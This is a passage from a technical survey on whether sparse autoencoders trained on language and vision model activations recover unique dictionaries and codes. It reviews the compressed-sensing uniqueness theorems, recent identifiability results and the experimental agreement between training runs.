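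A weaker version depends only on the coherence μ. If an activation is built from s atoms with generic coefficients, any code for it made entirely of other atoms must be large enough that the two codes together use more than √s/μ atoms. With s = 40 and coherence at the Welch bound, such an alternative would need at least 155 atoms. Tropp gives an example of an exception. When d is a perfect square, a d-dimensional signal of √d equally spaced spikes is also a sum of √d sine waves. The coherence condition therefore cannot be improved in general for arbitrary codes.

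The classical theorems also allow negative coefficients, which ReLU and TopK SAEs exclude. Requiring nonnegative coefficients leaves fewer possible codes, so a nonnegative code that was already unique stays unique, and others can become unique. For example, take three atoms in the plane at 120 degrees to each other. With signed coefficients, almost every point has three codes that use two atoms. With nonnegative coefficients, it has only one, because the point lies in the sector between exactly two of the atoms. The restriction does not help in the earlier example, where d₃ lies between d₁ and d₂, because both codes were already nonnegative.

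Requiring a nonnegative code changes the meaning of coherence. Nelson and colleagues cite evidence that trained SAEs often contain pairs of nearly opposite atoms, d and −d. Because coherence uses absolute values, such a pair brings it close to 1, and the theorem then covers almost no codes. But in a nonnegative code, one atom cannot replace the other, because they move the activation in opposite directions.

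### Noise and the restricted isometry property

All of these uniqueness results require x = Dz exactly. A generic dictionary can have the maximum spark and still contain two atoms with a cosine similarity of 0.9999. These atoms are only 0.014 apart, so an error of that size is enough to turn one into the other.

Candes and Tao (2004), in *Decoding by Linear Programming*, introduced a condition that measures how close atoms come to being dependent. The restricted isometry constant δₛ is the smallest number for which

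(1 − δₛ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δₛ)‖z‖²

holds for every code with at most s active atoms. A dictionary has the restricted isometry property (RIP) at sparsity s if δₛ is small enough for the theorem at hand. Small sets of atoms then behave almost like orthogonal directions, even though the whole dictionary is overcomplete.

To see what this implies for noisy data, suppose that z and z′ each use at most k atoms and reconstruct x to within a distance ε. Their reconstructions are at most 2ε apart, and z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries, so

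‖z − z′‖ ≤ 2ε / √(1 − δ₂ₖ)

When ε = 0, this is Candes and Tao's uniqueness result, which requires only δ₂ₖ < 1. They also proved that L1 minimisation finds the exact code of noiseless data under a condition about three times as strict.

Coherence bounds these constants, δₛ ≤ (s − 1)μ, so it gives some stability as well as uniqueness. Even at the Welch bound, two codes with 15 active atoms could differ by up to 8.4 times the reconstruction error ε, compared with 3.2 times for codes with 10 active atoms.

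At k = 40, the RIP concerns sets of 80 atoms, and a dictionary of 4,096 atoms has more than 10¹⁶⁹ such sets. For a typical set of 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, the value in place of 1 − δ₈₀ is about 0.46, so two codes could differ by about three times ε. But δ₈₀ depends on the worst set, which no search can find. Near the limit of the spark theorem, the factor multiplying ε is large even for typical sets, on the order of a thousand for 768 random atoms.

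Candes and Tao proved that random matrices satisfy their condition, but only at extreme sparsity. For a large dictionary with twice as many atoms as dimensions, their proof covers codes with up to 0.023 percent of coefficients nonzero, which is less than one coefficient for 4,096 atoms. They called these figures overly pessimistic. In their experiments, L1 minimisation succeeded with up to about 17 percent nonzero, several hundred times the proved limit. Exceeding that limit is therefore little evidence that recovery will fail.

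### When the lasso selects the right atoms

The lasso can select wrong atoms even when the true code is the sparsest. Its penalty shrinks the correct coefficients and so leaves part of the activation unexplained, and an inactive atom that matches the leftover part well enough becomes active. Let S be the true support, D_S the matrix of its atoms and s the vector of the signs of their coefficients. With the cost ‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁, shrinkage on the correct support leaves the residual (λ/2)w, where

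w = D_S (D_Sᵀ D_S)⁻¹ s

An inactive atom stays at zero if its match with this residual is less than λ/2. The irrepresentable condition is therefore

|dⱼ · w| < 1 for every inactive atom dⱼ

Zhao and Yu named the condition in 2006 and proved that it is sufficient and almost necessary for the lasso to select the right variables consistently. The true coefficients must also be large enough that shrinkage and noise do not push their estimates to zero. For nonnegative codes, the condition has no absolute value, because a strongly negative match cannot activate an atom.

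In the two-dimensional example, let d₁ and d₂ be active with positive coefficients. Then w = (1, 1), and its match with d₃ is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, so the lasso uses d₃. If d₁ and d₃ are active instead, the match with d₂ is 0.5 and the lasso selects the right pair. More generally, whenever an inactive atom of length 1 is a positive mixture of two or more orthogonal active atoms, its match with w exceeds 1. The atom for French legal text described earlier is such a mixture, so the lasso would use it even if the network added the two parts separately.

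Tropp's exact recovery condition requires the same inequality for every possible choice of signs, which is much harder to satisfy. In a dictionary of random directions, with 40 active atoms in 768 dimensions, the matches of the inactive atoms with w are roughly Gaussian with standard deviation 0.23. The largest of the 4,056 matches stays below 1 for about nine supports in ten. Yet for a typical inactive atom, some choice of the 40 signs would raise the match to about 1.18. A typical code is therefore recovered even though some other codes on the same support are not.

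Wainwright proved in 2009 that the lasso has a sharp threshold in this random setting. As the problem grows, the lasso recovers the support with high probability if d exceeds about 2k log(m − k), and fails below that. For k = 40 and m = 4,096, the threshold is about 665 dimensions, fewer than the 768 available. A solver that searches for each code could therefore recover 40 features from a layer of this width if their directions were random and the noise were small. Recovery with a single linear map is harder because, according to Shi and colleagues, the width needed to read back every combination of k nonzero features is nearly quadratic in k.

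Learned atoms are not random directions, and the features of a text do not occur in random combinations. Related features may have overlapping directions and also appear together, which places the overlaps exactly where they do most harm. (The block versions of these conditions, which accompany the group lasso, tolerate overlap inside a block.)

### A stable dictionary with unstable codes

To prove that stable atoms do not guarantee stable codes, Nelson and colleagues used a dictionary with k orthogonal atoms e₁, …, e_k and two further atoms in the plane of the last two, proportional to

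e_{k−1} + κe_k and κe_{k−1} + e_k

with κ between 0 and 1. All remaining atoms lie in the k-dimensional space that the first k atoms span. Any reconstruction that involves the special plane can then use either the last two orthogonal atoms or the two slanted ones.

The theorem proves that a dictionary with this property exists, but the dictionary is extreme. With k = 40, all 4,096 atoms would occupy 40 of the 768 dimensions, and some of the alternative codes need negative coefficients. The theorem shows that comparing atoms between two SAEs cannot establish that their codes agree, but it does not show that trained dictionaries have this property.

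Nelson and colleagues obtained a positive result by weakening the RIP. Their approximate version requires the inequality to hold only on the union of any two supports that occur in the data. A set of atoms may therefore be nearly dependent as long as no two observed supports together contain the whole set. The guarantee then applies only to the distribution of activations on which the supports were observed.

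Their theorem compares two SAEs with the same k and width. It concludes that, after reordering and sign changes, both the atoms and the codes agree up to errors that shrink to zero with the reconstruction error. It assumes the following of the SAEs and the data:

- Both dictionaries satisfy the approximate RIP with a constant δ < 1.
- For every atom, two observed supports have that atom and no other in common. For every pair of atoms, there are also two disjoint observed supports that contain one each.
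- The codes that share a support fill a region of positive volume in k dimensions, instead of lying on a thinner surface.
- Both SAEs reconstruct every activation to within ε, and ε is below a limit that depends on k, δ and the diversity of the codes.
- The activations are bounded, and the coefficients are the best least-squares fit on their support.

The proof treats each support as a flat k-dimensional patch. If enough varied activations lie close to both a patch of the first SAE and a patch of the second, the two patches must almost coincide. So if two patches of the first SAE share a single atom, the corresponding patches of the second also share one, and these atoms must point in nearly the same direction. Once the atoms match, the approximate RIP makes the codes match too.

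Nelson and colleagues later formalised the argument in the proof checker Lean, with help from an AI model, and found a gap. The original assumption provided varied activations that share a support in the first SAE, but the proof needs them to share a support in the second SAE as well. Requiring positive volume fixes this. The formal proof also showed that the theorem doesn't need the least-squares or disjoint-support assumptions.

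Some of the remaining assumptions exclude plausible features. Suppose that one atom represents "mentions an animal" and another "mentions a dog". If the dog atom never occurs without the animal atom, every support that contains the dog atom also contains the animal atom, so no two supports have only the dog atom in common. If two atoms together represent a position on a circle of fixed radius, their coefficients lie on a curve and don't fill an area. Nelson and colleagues regard codes with fewer than k degrees of freedom as pathological, but such codes would be normal for features of this kind.

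The theorem also does not establish whether a dictionary is the true one. Two SAEs could agree almost perfectly and still both represent French legal text with an atom that the network does not use.

### Three changes to the SAE

Nelson and colleagues call their model the identifiable SAE. It changes a TopK SAE in three ways:

1. The encoder keeps the k coefficients with the largest absolute values, so coefficients can be negative and a single atom can replace an opposite pair. This rule comes from earlier work by Zhu and colleagues.
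2. The loss includes a penalty on overlap among the 2k atoms with the largest encoder outputs for each input. These atoms are the likeliest to be confused with each other.
3. In one version, the encoder takes five steps in the manner of Gregor and LeCun's network, with a learned matrix through which the latents influence each other.

The learned matrix has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, almost three times as many as the encoder and decoder together. Training on 512 million Pythia activations took about five hours, compared with four for the TopK SAE.

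For each design, they trained several SAEs with different random seeds and compared them in pairs, matching the atoms one to one by cosine similarity. Dictionary similarity is the average absolute cosine of the matched atoms. Support overlap is the number of matched atoms active in both codes divided by the number active in either. Code error is the distance between the matched codes divided by their average length.

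The synthetic data consisted of exact sums of 40 atoms from a random dictionary of 4,096. The real activations came from layer 12 of Pythia-160M and from image patches in the vision model DINOv2. Within each group in the table, each row adds one change to the row above it.

| Data | SAE | Squared reconstruction error | Dictionary similarity | Support overlap | Code error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
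| Synthetic | TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.882 |
| | Signed coefficients | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.557 |
| | Overlap penalty | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.558 |
| | Multistep encoder | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.020 |
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.492 |
| | Signed coefficients | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.212 |
| | Overlap penalty | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.256 |
| | Multistep encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.297 |
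| DINOv2 | TopK | 0.217 | 0.836 | 0.519 | 0.442 |
| | Signed coefficients | 0.235 | 0.862 | 0.524 | 0.424 |
| | Overlap penalty | 0.237 | 0.846 | 0.585 | 0.372 |
| | Multistep encoder | 0.191 | 0.807 | 0.356 | 0.451 |

On the synthetic data, the multistep encoder almost eliminated the differences between runs. It also did well when the true atoms formed clusters, with a dictionary similarity of 0.932 and a support overlap of 0.873. These tests put the TopK SAE at a disadvantage because half of the true coefficients were negative.

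On Pythia, the same encoder had the lowest reconstruction error, but its dictionaries and supports were less stable than the TopK SAE's. The encoder's support overlap was 0.375, which means two runs shared about 22 of their 40 active atoms. Its code error was still lower than the TopK SAE's, which would make sense if the runs agreed on the large coefficients and disagreed on many small ones. Signed coefficients alone gave the most stable Pythia codes, with about 31 shared atoms. Adding the overlap penalty reduced agreement on Pythia but increased it on DINOv2.

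Nelson and colleagues attribute the multistep encoder's poor stability to optimisation, because stability fell even though the encoder reached the lowest reconstruction error. The data may also contribute. Unlike the synthetic activations, Pythia's activations may not have an exact sparse code in a fixed dictionary, in which case a more flexible encoder could find more ways to reach a similar error. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

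They also tested the dictionaries without the encoders, by computing new codes with orthogonal matching pursuit. On Pythia, the overlap penalty raised the agreement between these codes from 0.398 to 0.472, so it improved the dictionary in the way intended. But for all four designs, the codes from matching pursuit agreed less than those from the SAEs' own encoders. If the dictionaries had been well conditioned overall, matching pursuit should have done at least as well.

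More stable latents were not consistently more useful. In a test that involved removing a misleading concept from a classifier by switching off latents, the TopK SAE scored 0.381 and the multistep version scored 0.293. A simple classifier detected known concepts about equally well from the latents of all four designs.

### Which guarantees hold for the Pythia SAEs

The coherence theorem does not apply because no dictionary of this shape can meet its condition at k = 40. If the learned dictionary is generic, the spark theorem does apply to the reconstruction, so no other set of 40 atoms gives exactly the same one. The theorem does not extend to the activation, which differs from the reconstruction, and other codes may approximate the activation just as well.

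That distance is large. Nelson and colleagues scaled the activations to length 1, so a squared error of 0.166 corresponds to a typical error ε of about 0.4. Even if all relevant sets of atoms were orthogonal, the stability bound would allow two codes of length about 1 to differ by 2ε, or 0.8. The bound therefore guarantees less agreement than has been observed between actual SAEs.

The measurements also don't establish the approximate RIP. Nelson and colleagues measured the average squared deviation from 1 of the eigenvalues of D_SᵀD_S, and found 0.183 for the TopK SAE and 0.114 with the overlap penalty, which is close to the roughly 0.10 that random directions would give. But the RIP depends on the eigenvalue farthest from 1, not on the average. With 80 atoms, an average above 0.013 is compatible with an eigenvalue of zero, which would mean that the atoms are linearly dependent.

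Measured errors are far larger than the near-identifiability theorem allows. For k = 40 and activations of length 1, the theorem requires ε to be at most about 0.007, even with the most favourable values of the other constants. The Pythia SAEs have errors about sixty times this limit. The multistep encoder's error on synthetic data is several times the limit, yet the encoder is still almost perfectly stable, so meeting the limit is far from necessary for stability.

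Whether the irrepresentable condition holds is still unknown, but it is the easiest of these conditions to test. For each observed support, the test requires inverting one 40-by-40 matrix and computing the matches of the 4,056 inactive atoms with w. If the condition fails, the test would identify the atom that the lasso would wrongly activate. If it holds, the lasso could recover codes with that support and those signs, provided that the noise is small and the learned dictionary is the network's own.

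## When the data determine the dictionary

The results above take the dictionary D as known. Researchers who train an SAE have only the activations, and a different dictionary might fit these just as well with codes that are just as sparse. Several theorems show that the data determine the dictionary, up to the order, sign and scale of its atoms. But they assume cleaner data than any language model provides, and the most general ones need impossibly large amounts of it. In experiments, SAEs have shared between a quarter and almost three quarters of their latents, depending on which SAEs the researchers compared and what they counted as a match.

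### Atoms as intersections of subspaces

If a dictionary has three atoms in three dimensions and every signal is a weighted sum of exactly two of them, the signals lie on three planes through the origin, one for each pair of atoms. Any two of these planes intersect along the atom their pairs share, so finding the planes reveals the atoms. Three signals almost never lie on one plane through the origin unless they all use the same pair of atoms, so three signals from each pair, nine in all, determine the dictionary.

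Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*, proved a version of this for overcomplete dictionaries. A support of k atoms spans a k-dimensional subspace, and k + 1 signals are enough to reveal it. Hillar and Sommer (2011) list the premises of the theorem in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* It compares two dictionaries that reproduce the same signals, and concludes that they are the same if:

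- Both have m atoms, and every signal is an exact sum of exactly k of them.
- The spark of each exceeds 2k, so that its codes are unique.
- Every possible support occurs in at least k + 1 signals.
- The coefficients are varied. Any k + 1 signals with the same support span the whole k-dimensional subspace, and any k + 1 signals with different supports are linearly independent.

These conditions apply to the second dictionary as well as the true one, but the second could be anything that a learning algorithm produces. Hillar and Sommer removed the conditions on the second dictionary, requiring only that it have m atoms and codes with at most k of them active. Any algorithm that reconstructs all the signals within these limits has therefore found the true dictionary.

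A dictionary can be correct without looking meaningful. In one experiment, researchers used a random matrix to compress image patches to half their dimensions, then learned a dictionary for the compressed patches. The atoms looked like noise, but correlating each coefficient with the original patches recovered the striped patterns of Olshausen and Field. Interpretability researchers similarly label latents by looking at the inputs that activate them instead of at the atoms.

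Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, relaxed three more premises. Their theorem allows noise. If the second dictionary reconstructs every signal to within a small enough ε, its atoms differ from the true ones by at most a constant times ε. The theorem also doesn't need every possible support to occur, only that the supports containing any given atom have no other atom in common. For example, if nine atoms are arranged in a three-by-three grid and each row and each column is a support, every atom is the only one shared by its row and its column, so 6 of the 84 possible supports are enough. For m atoms, m supports suffice.

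When fewer supports occur, the spark condition can also be weaker. Garfinkle and Hillar give an example with six atoms and k = 2 in which four of the atoms are linearly dependent, so some codes are not unique. The dictionary is still recoverable, because no two of the supports that occur contain all four between them. Nelson and colleagues' approximate RIP relies on the same idea.

The third relaxation allows the learned dictionary to be larger than the true one, which matters for SAEs because nobody knows how many features a network has. But the guarantee weakens quickly as the number of surplus atoms grows. Suppose the 4,096 true atoms are arranged in a circle and each run of 40 neighbours is a support. The theorem guarantees recovery of 2,146 true atoms with 50 surplus atoms, but only one with 105.

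### The amount of data

With m = 4,096 and k = 40, there are about 3 × 10⁹⁶ possible supports. The 2006 theorem requires 41 signals for each, or about 10⁹⁸ in total, compared with the 512 million activations behind the Pythia SAEs. The later theorems relax the premises, but they don't reduce the number of signals:

| Theorem | Distinct supports | Signals |
|---|---|---|
| Aharon and colleagues | 3 × 10⁹⁶ | 10⁹⁸ |
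| Hillar and Sommer, random coefficients | 3 × 10⁹⁶ | 10⁹⁸ |
| Hillar and Sommer, one set of codes that works for every suitable dictionary | 3 × 10⁹⁶ | 4 × 10¹⁹⁴ |
| Garfinkle and Hillar | 4,096 | 5 × 10¹⁰¹ |

Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem requires only 4,096 supports but an enormous number of signals for each, because it places no limit on the supports that the second dictionary uses. Signals with the same true support could be scattered over all 3 × 10⁹⁶ supports of the second dictionary. To identify a subspace, at least 40 of these signals must share a support in the second dictionary, and only a huge number of signals guarantees that.

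If the second dictionary also used only 4,096 supports, the same argument would require about 650 million signals, close to the number Nelson and colleagues used. The obstacle is therefore the number of possible combinations, not the number of atoms. Text probably isn't limited to so few combinations, because two activations will rarely have all 40 active atoms in common. These figures are all sufficient, but far fewer signals may be enough. In simulations with small sets of supports, Garfinkle and Hillar found that the argument almost always succeeds with a small fraction of the signals needed for certainty.

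### Algorithms that find the dictionary

A uniqueness theorem doesn't provide a way to find the dictionary. In 2012, Spielman, Wang and Wright gave an algorithm with a guarantee for dictionaries that have as many atoms as dimensions. If the signals are the columns of a matrix Y and their codes are the columns of Z, then Y = DZ, where D is the dictionary. When D is square and invertible, every row of Z is a linear combination of rows of Y. If the codes are also random and sparse, the rows of Z are the sparsest such combinations, so an algorithm can search for them without knowing D. Up to a constant factor, m log m signals determine a dictionary of m atoms. For 768 atoms, m log m is roughly 5,000. The efficient algorithm needs more signals, with at most about √m atoms active in each. The method doesn't extend to overcomplete dictionaries, because Y then has too few rows to produce all the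 rows of Z.

In *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding* (2015), Arora, Ge, Ma and Moitra covered overcomplete dictionaries. One of their algorithms resembles an SAE. It computes how well each atom matches the signal, sets small matches to zero, and then moves the active atoms towards the residual. They proved that this algorithm approaches the true dictionary if it starts close enough, and gave a separate procedure for finding such a start. Ignoring logarithmic factors, each step needs on the order of mk signals, or about 160,000 for the Pythia dimensions.

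The assumptions are strict, however. The atoms must overlap little, and active coefficients must not be too small. The number of active atoms must stay below about √d / log d. Ignoring the unknown constant, that is about 4 for d = 768, a tenth of the 40 that the SAEs use. Pairs of atoms must also occur together about as often as they would by chance, but in text, "French" and "Paris" occur together far more often.

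A weaker guarantee is local identifiability, which means that no small change to the true dictionary lowers the objective. Gribonval and Schnass proved in 2010 that the true dictionary is usually a local minimum of the L1 objective if it is square, its atoms overlap little and the codes are random. Again, about m log m signals suffice for m atoms. In *Local Identifiability of ℓ₁-minimization Dictionary Learning*, Wu and Yu (2015) found a sufficient and almost necessary condition for local identifiability. It allows on the order of 1/μ² active atoms, where μ is the coherence, whereas the coherence theorem for known dictionaries allows only about 1/(2μ). In simulations with a coherence of 0.5 and five active atoms, *Unique Sharp Local Minimum in ℓ₁-minimization Complete Dictionary Learning* (2019) found that about 16.5m + 63 signals gave local identifiability half the time, or about 1,200 signals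 for 70 atoms.

The objective can have other local minima, and training can end in any of them. Two training runs can therefore find different dictionaries even when a local guarantee holds.

### Recovery theorems for sparse autoencoders

Researchers have recently proved versions of these results for neural networks. Zhou and Klindt show that sparse coding can recover the individual hidden variables behind a classification task if the variables are sparse, the layer is wide enough to encode them linearly, and the encoding satisfies a spark condition. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) drops the assumption that the number of features is known and identifies the smallest set of features that meets its conditions.

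Two further papers analyse the SAE itself. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study an SAE without biases whose encoder is the transpose of its decoder in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*. They prove that the true atoms minimise the reconstruction loss in the limit where features are so rare that almost every activation contains at most one. This solution is also unique if the number of latents equals the number of features. The proof requires that no two feature directions have a positive dot product, so that when a feature occurs alone, ReLU keeps the other latents at zero.

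This last condition is very restrictive. At most 2d directions in d dimensions can have no positive dot products with each other, so a 768-dimensional layer could have at most 1,536 features. The pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found in their toy network violates the condition because it places five directions in two dimensions, where the limit is four.

Cui and colleagues also show that an SAE can get feature strengths wrong when features are less sparse. In one example, three features share two dimensions, and the second and third point in opposite directions. The true strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, but an SAE with the optimal weights outputs 0.5, 0.2 and 0 because the opposite features largely cancel. The second feature, which is actually the strongest, appears weaker than the first, and the third is missing.

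*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) allows the encoder and decoder to differ and covers several relatives of the SAE. It replaces the loss with a simpler one that sums the errors for each feature occurring alone. With 4,096 features, the bound on the error of this approximation applies only if each feature is active on at most one input in 4,096. An average input then has at most one active feature, compared with 40 active latents per input in the Pythia SAEs. Even at that limit, the bound is as large as the worst possible reconstruction error, so it is informative only for much rarer features.

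Within this approximation, the loss is zero exactly when the SAE reconstructs each feature correctly on its own. Tang and colleagues point out that an SAE with more latents than features can achieve this without finding any of the features. A small example shows how. Let French text be (1, 0) and legal text (0, 1), and use three atoms at 45 degrees to them:

(0.71, 0.71), (0.71, −0.71), (−0.71, 0.71)

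If the encoder is the transpose of this dictionary followed by ReLU, the autoencoder reconstructs every nonnegative mixture of French and legal text, up to rounding, with at most two active latents. One latent is active on all of these inputs, a second only when there is more French than legal content, and a third only when there is more legal than French content, so no latent represents either feature.

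A TopK SAE with k = 2 has the same loss with these atoms as with the true ones. With k = 1, the true atoms give a lower loss, because each feature needs two of the false atoms when it occurs alone. An L1 penalty is lower with the true atoms for inputs with one feature, but lower with the false atoms for inputs with both at equal strength, where the coefficients add up to 1.41 instead of 2. Whether the optimum is the true dictionary therefore depends on the sparsity level and the mix of inputs.

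Training may also stop short of the optimum. In an example by Tang and colleagues, one latent is active for two orthogonal features and a second latent is never active. The loss is 1 when it could be 0, but no small change to the encoder alone reduces it, nor does any change to the decoder alone. Tang and colleagues propose fixing some latents to known feature directions. This improved recovery of the other features in their tests, but it requires knowing some features already.

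### Agreement between training runs

Since the true dictionary of a real network is unknown, researchers train the SAE again and compare the results. Nelson and colleagues call agreement between runs a prerequisite for recovering true concepts. If two runs disagree about a latent, at least one of them has failed to recover the true dictionary.

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares SAEs that differ only in the random seed that sets their initial weights. In SAEs with 131,072 latents trained on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the latents had a counterpart under another seed. Agreement was low across three language models and several SAE designs. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were more consistent across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at a similar sparsity.

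In a paper the same year, Song and colleagues were more optimistic and argued that the field should prioritize consistency. Their TopK SAEs on language model activations reached 0.80 on a measure that, like the dictionary similarity described earlier, averages the cosines of matched atoms. In experiments on synthetic data, this score was also a good indicator of how well the SAEs had recovered the true features. Nelson and colleagues' TopK SAEs on Pythia scored about the same, although their codes agreed much less.

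The two results are closer than they look, because Paulo and Belrose report the share of latents that match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, while Song and colleagues report an average similarity. If 30 percent of pairs matched perfectly and the rest fell just below 0.7, the average would be about 0.79. An average of 0.80 guarantees only that a third of the pairs reach 0.7, so Song and colleagues' score doesn't show that most latents are the same in both runs.

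The threshold is also lenient in one respect, since a cosine similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. The atom for French legal text in the earlier example, (0.6, 0.8), has a similarity of 0.8 with the atom for legal text, so the two would count as a match even though only the first is a mixture.

### Canonical units

Some researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would give a definitive list of a network's features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* calls a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no unit splits into smaller ones. The paper tests completeness and atomicity by comparing SAEs of different widths.

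The researchers tested completeness with eight SAEs trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two trained on Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. They added latents from a wider SAE to a narrower one and measured the reconstruction error. A latent that lowered the error carried information the narrower SAE lacked, while one that raised it duplicated information already represented there. For the two narrowest GPT-2 SAEs, latents with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to their closest counterpart usually reduced the error, and more similar ones usually increased it. Wider SAEs contain new latents as well as finer versions of old ones, so the narrow SAEs are incomplete.

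To test whether the atoms of an SAE could be broken down further, the researchers trained a second SAE on them. It represented each atom as a sum of a small number of more basic directions. For example, the atom for "Einstein" decomposed into directions for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The second SAE's directions resembled the latents of narrower SAEs.

The paper explains such composites with an example of coloured shapes. With three colours and three shapes, an SAE can use six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and activate two at a time. An SAE with nine latents can assign one to each combination, such as "blue square", and activate only one at a time. The wider SAE is sparser, but its latents are less basic. The paper concludes that training ever larger SAEs is unlikely to produce a canonical list, and that researchers should choose a width to suit the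 task.

### A theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a definitive list may exist after all. They assume that every activation is an exact, nonnegative sum of at most K atoms from a dictionary of M atoms. They also assume a lower bound on the length of such sums,

‖Dv‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every v with at most 2K nonzero entries

where γ is a positive constant. This is one half of the restricted isometry property, and it guarantees that every code is unique.

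Earlier uniqueness theorems compare dictionaries with the same number of atoms and the same sparsity. Peng and colleagues let both vary. For M = 4,096 and K = 40, their first theorem has these consequences for any dictionary that reproduces all activations exactly and satisfies the same lower bound at its own sparsity level:

- It cannot use fewer than 40 atoms per activation, however many atoms it has.
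- If it has fewer than 4,096 atoms, it needs at least 80 active atoms for some activation.
- If it has 4,096 atoms and uses at most 40, it is the true dictionary.

The proof connects each true atom to the atoms that the other dictionary uses to represent it. If the other dictionary needs fewer than 2K active atoms, these connections can pair each true atom with a different atom in the other dictionary, so the other dictionary has at least M atoms.

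The theorem requires every combination of K atoms to occur, with coefficients so varied that no finite number of smaller subspaces contains them. No finite set of texts can satisfy this when K is at least 2, so the theorem describes what a network could represent and gives no sample size. The coloured shapes also fail the condition, because nothing is entirely red and entirely blue at once. If each colour and shape has a fixed strength, nine atoms, one for each colour-shape pair, can reproduce the data with one active atom instead of two. This no longer works when the strengths vary independently, because the vectors for a faint blue, sharply drawn square and a bright blue, vaguely drawn one have different directions.

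The lower bound also excludes some plausible dictionaries from the comparison in advance. For example, a dictionary with atoms for French, legal text and their exact mixture is excluded when K is at least 2, because those three atoms are linearly dependent. Ordinary SAE training does not prevent such a dictionary.

### The most prevalent atoms first

SAEs usually have fewer latents than a network has features, and they reconstruct activations only approximately. Peng and colleagues' second theorem covers this case and predicts that a small dictionary contains the most prevalent atoms. Let pᵢ be the probability that atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these probabilities over all atoms except the m most prevalent. Then a dictionary of size m recovers every atom with

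pᵢ ≥ C T(m)

for some constant C that depends on neither m nor M. "Recovers" means that some learned atom points in nearly the same direction, and that its latent is active on nearly the same inputs.

The dictionary must have the correct sparsity K, and its loss must be within a constant factor of the lowest possible. Every activation must contain exactly K atoms, with coefficients spread over their whole range. No atom may always occur with the same other atom, since the data could not separate them.

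This guarantee covers only a small number of atoms. If prevalence falls as a power of rank, pᵢ ∝ i^(−α) with α greater than 1, the number is on the order of m^(1 − 1/α). With α = 2 and m = 4,096, that is about 64, ignoring the unknown constant. Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share of the atoms in simulations and think a stronger theorem is possible.

Ruling out atoms that always occur together also rules out hierarchies such as "animal" and "dog". A third theorem covers families of one parent and two children, where exactly one child is active whenever the parent is. For sufficiently prevalent families, a dictionary of the right sparsity identifies when the parent and each child are active, but may not recover their directions. One can subtract some of the parent's direction from a child's atom and raise the parent's coefficient to compensate, without changing the reconstruction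 or the set of active latents.

### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested three predictions of the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. Gemini Embedding 2 produces vectors with 3,072 dimensions, and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B produces vectors with 4,096. They trained TopK SAEs on embeddings of 90 million texts, with widths from 512 to 131,072, and raised k from 32 for the narrowest to 128 for the widest.

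If small dictionaries contain the most prevalent atoms, many of their latents should reappear in all larger ones. Peng and colleagues matched the latents of the smallest SAE, which has 4,096, one to one with those of each of the five wider SAEs, requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For the Gemini model, 72.6 percent of the latents had a match in all five, and for Nemotron 69.4 percent did. When they instead compared the latents' activity across texts, requiring a correlation of at least 0.7, the figures were 59.7 and 66.4 percent. More prevalent latents were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts. Results were similar with k fixed at 128.

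The second prediction is that two SAEs trained on different texts should share the atoms that are prevalent in both texts. All SAEs had 16,384 latents and k = 64. One comparison set Wikipedia-based datasets against the rest, and another split the datasets at random. Across all pairs, 26 to 59 percent of the atoms matched. With principal component analysis, at most 15 percent matched and the median was 1 percent, so similarity between the texts doesn't easily explain the overlap.

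The third prediction is that wide SAEs recover both parents and children. Peng and colleagues used three hierarchies with known labels: the first letters of words, cities and the regions that contain them, and biological species. For each label, they picked the latent that detected it best on one set of examples, then measured that latent's accuracy on another set. At every level of all three hierarchies, average accuracy was highest with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. A wider SAE has more latents to choose from, which may account for part of this improvement.

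In some cases, a parent latent disappeared as the SAEs got wider and then came back. The narrowest Gemini SAE had a latent for text beginning with "a". At intermediate widths, this latent missed many cases, while others represented "ab", "ap" or "as". The widest SAE had a latent for "a" in general alongside the narrower ones. Peng and colleagues explain this with "molecules", learned atoms that mix several true ones. Suppose a family has one parent and two children, but the dictionary has room for only two atoms. It does best by learning two atoms that each mix the parent with one child, so no latent is active for the whole family. With room for three atoms, it can represent the parent and both children separately.

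But the dip vanished when the narrower SAEs had the same k as the widest. The parent may therefore be lost mainly because k is too small, not because there are too few latents.

### Whether the results conflict

The low agreement between seeds and the high persistence across widths are compatible because they concern different sets of latents. About 3,000 of the 4,096 latents in the Gemini SAE persisted, which is 2.3 percent of the number in the widest SAE. Two SAEs with 131,072 latents could both contain these 3,000 and still differ in most of the rest. We would expect this from the theory of Peng and colleagues, which guarantees only the most prevalent atoms, whereas Paulo and Belrose's figure includes the many rare latents. Paulo and Belrose also studied the internal activations of a language model, while Peng and colleagues studied embeddings of whole texts, which may have a different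 structure.

New latents in wider SAEs are not evidence against atomic features either. If small dictionaries contain only the most prevalent atoms, they are incomplete, and wider ones can add atoms they missed.

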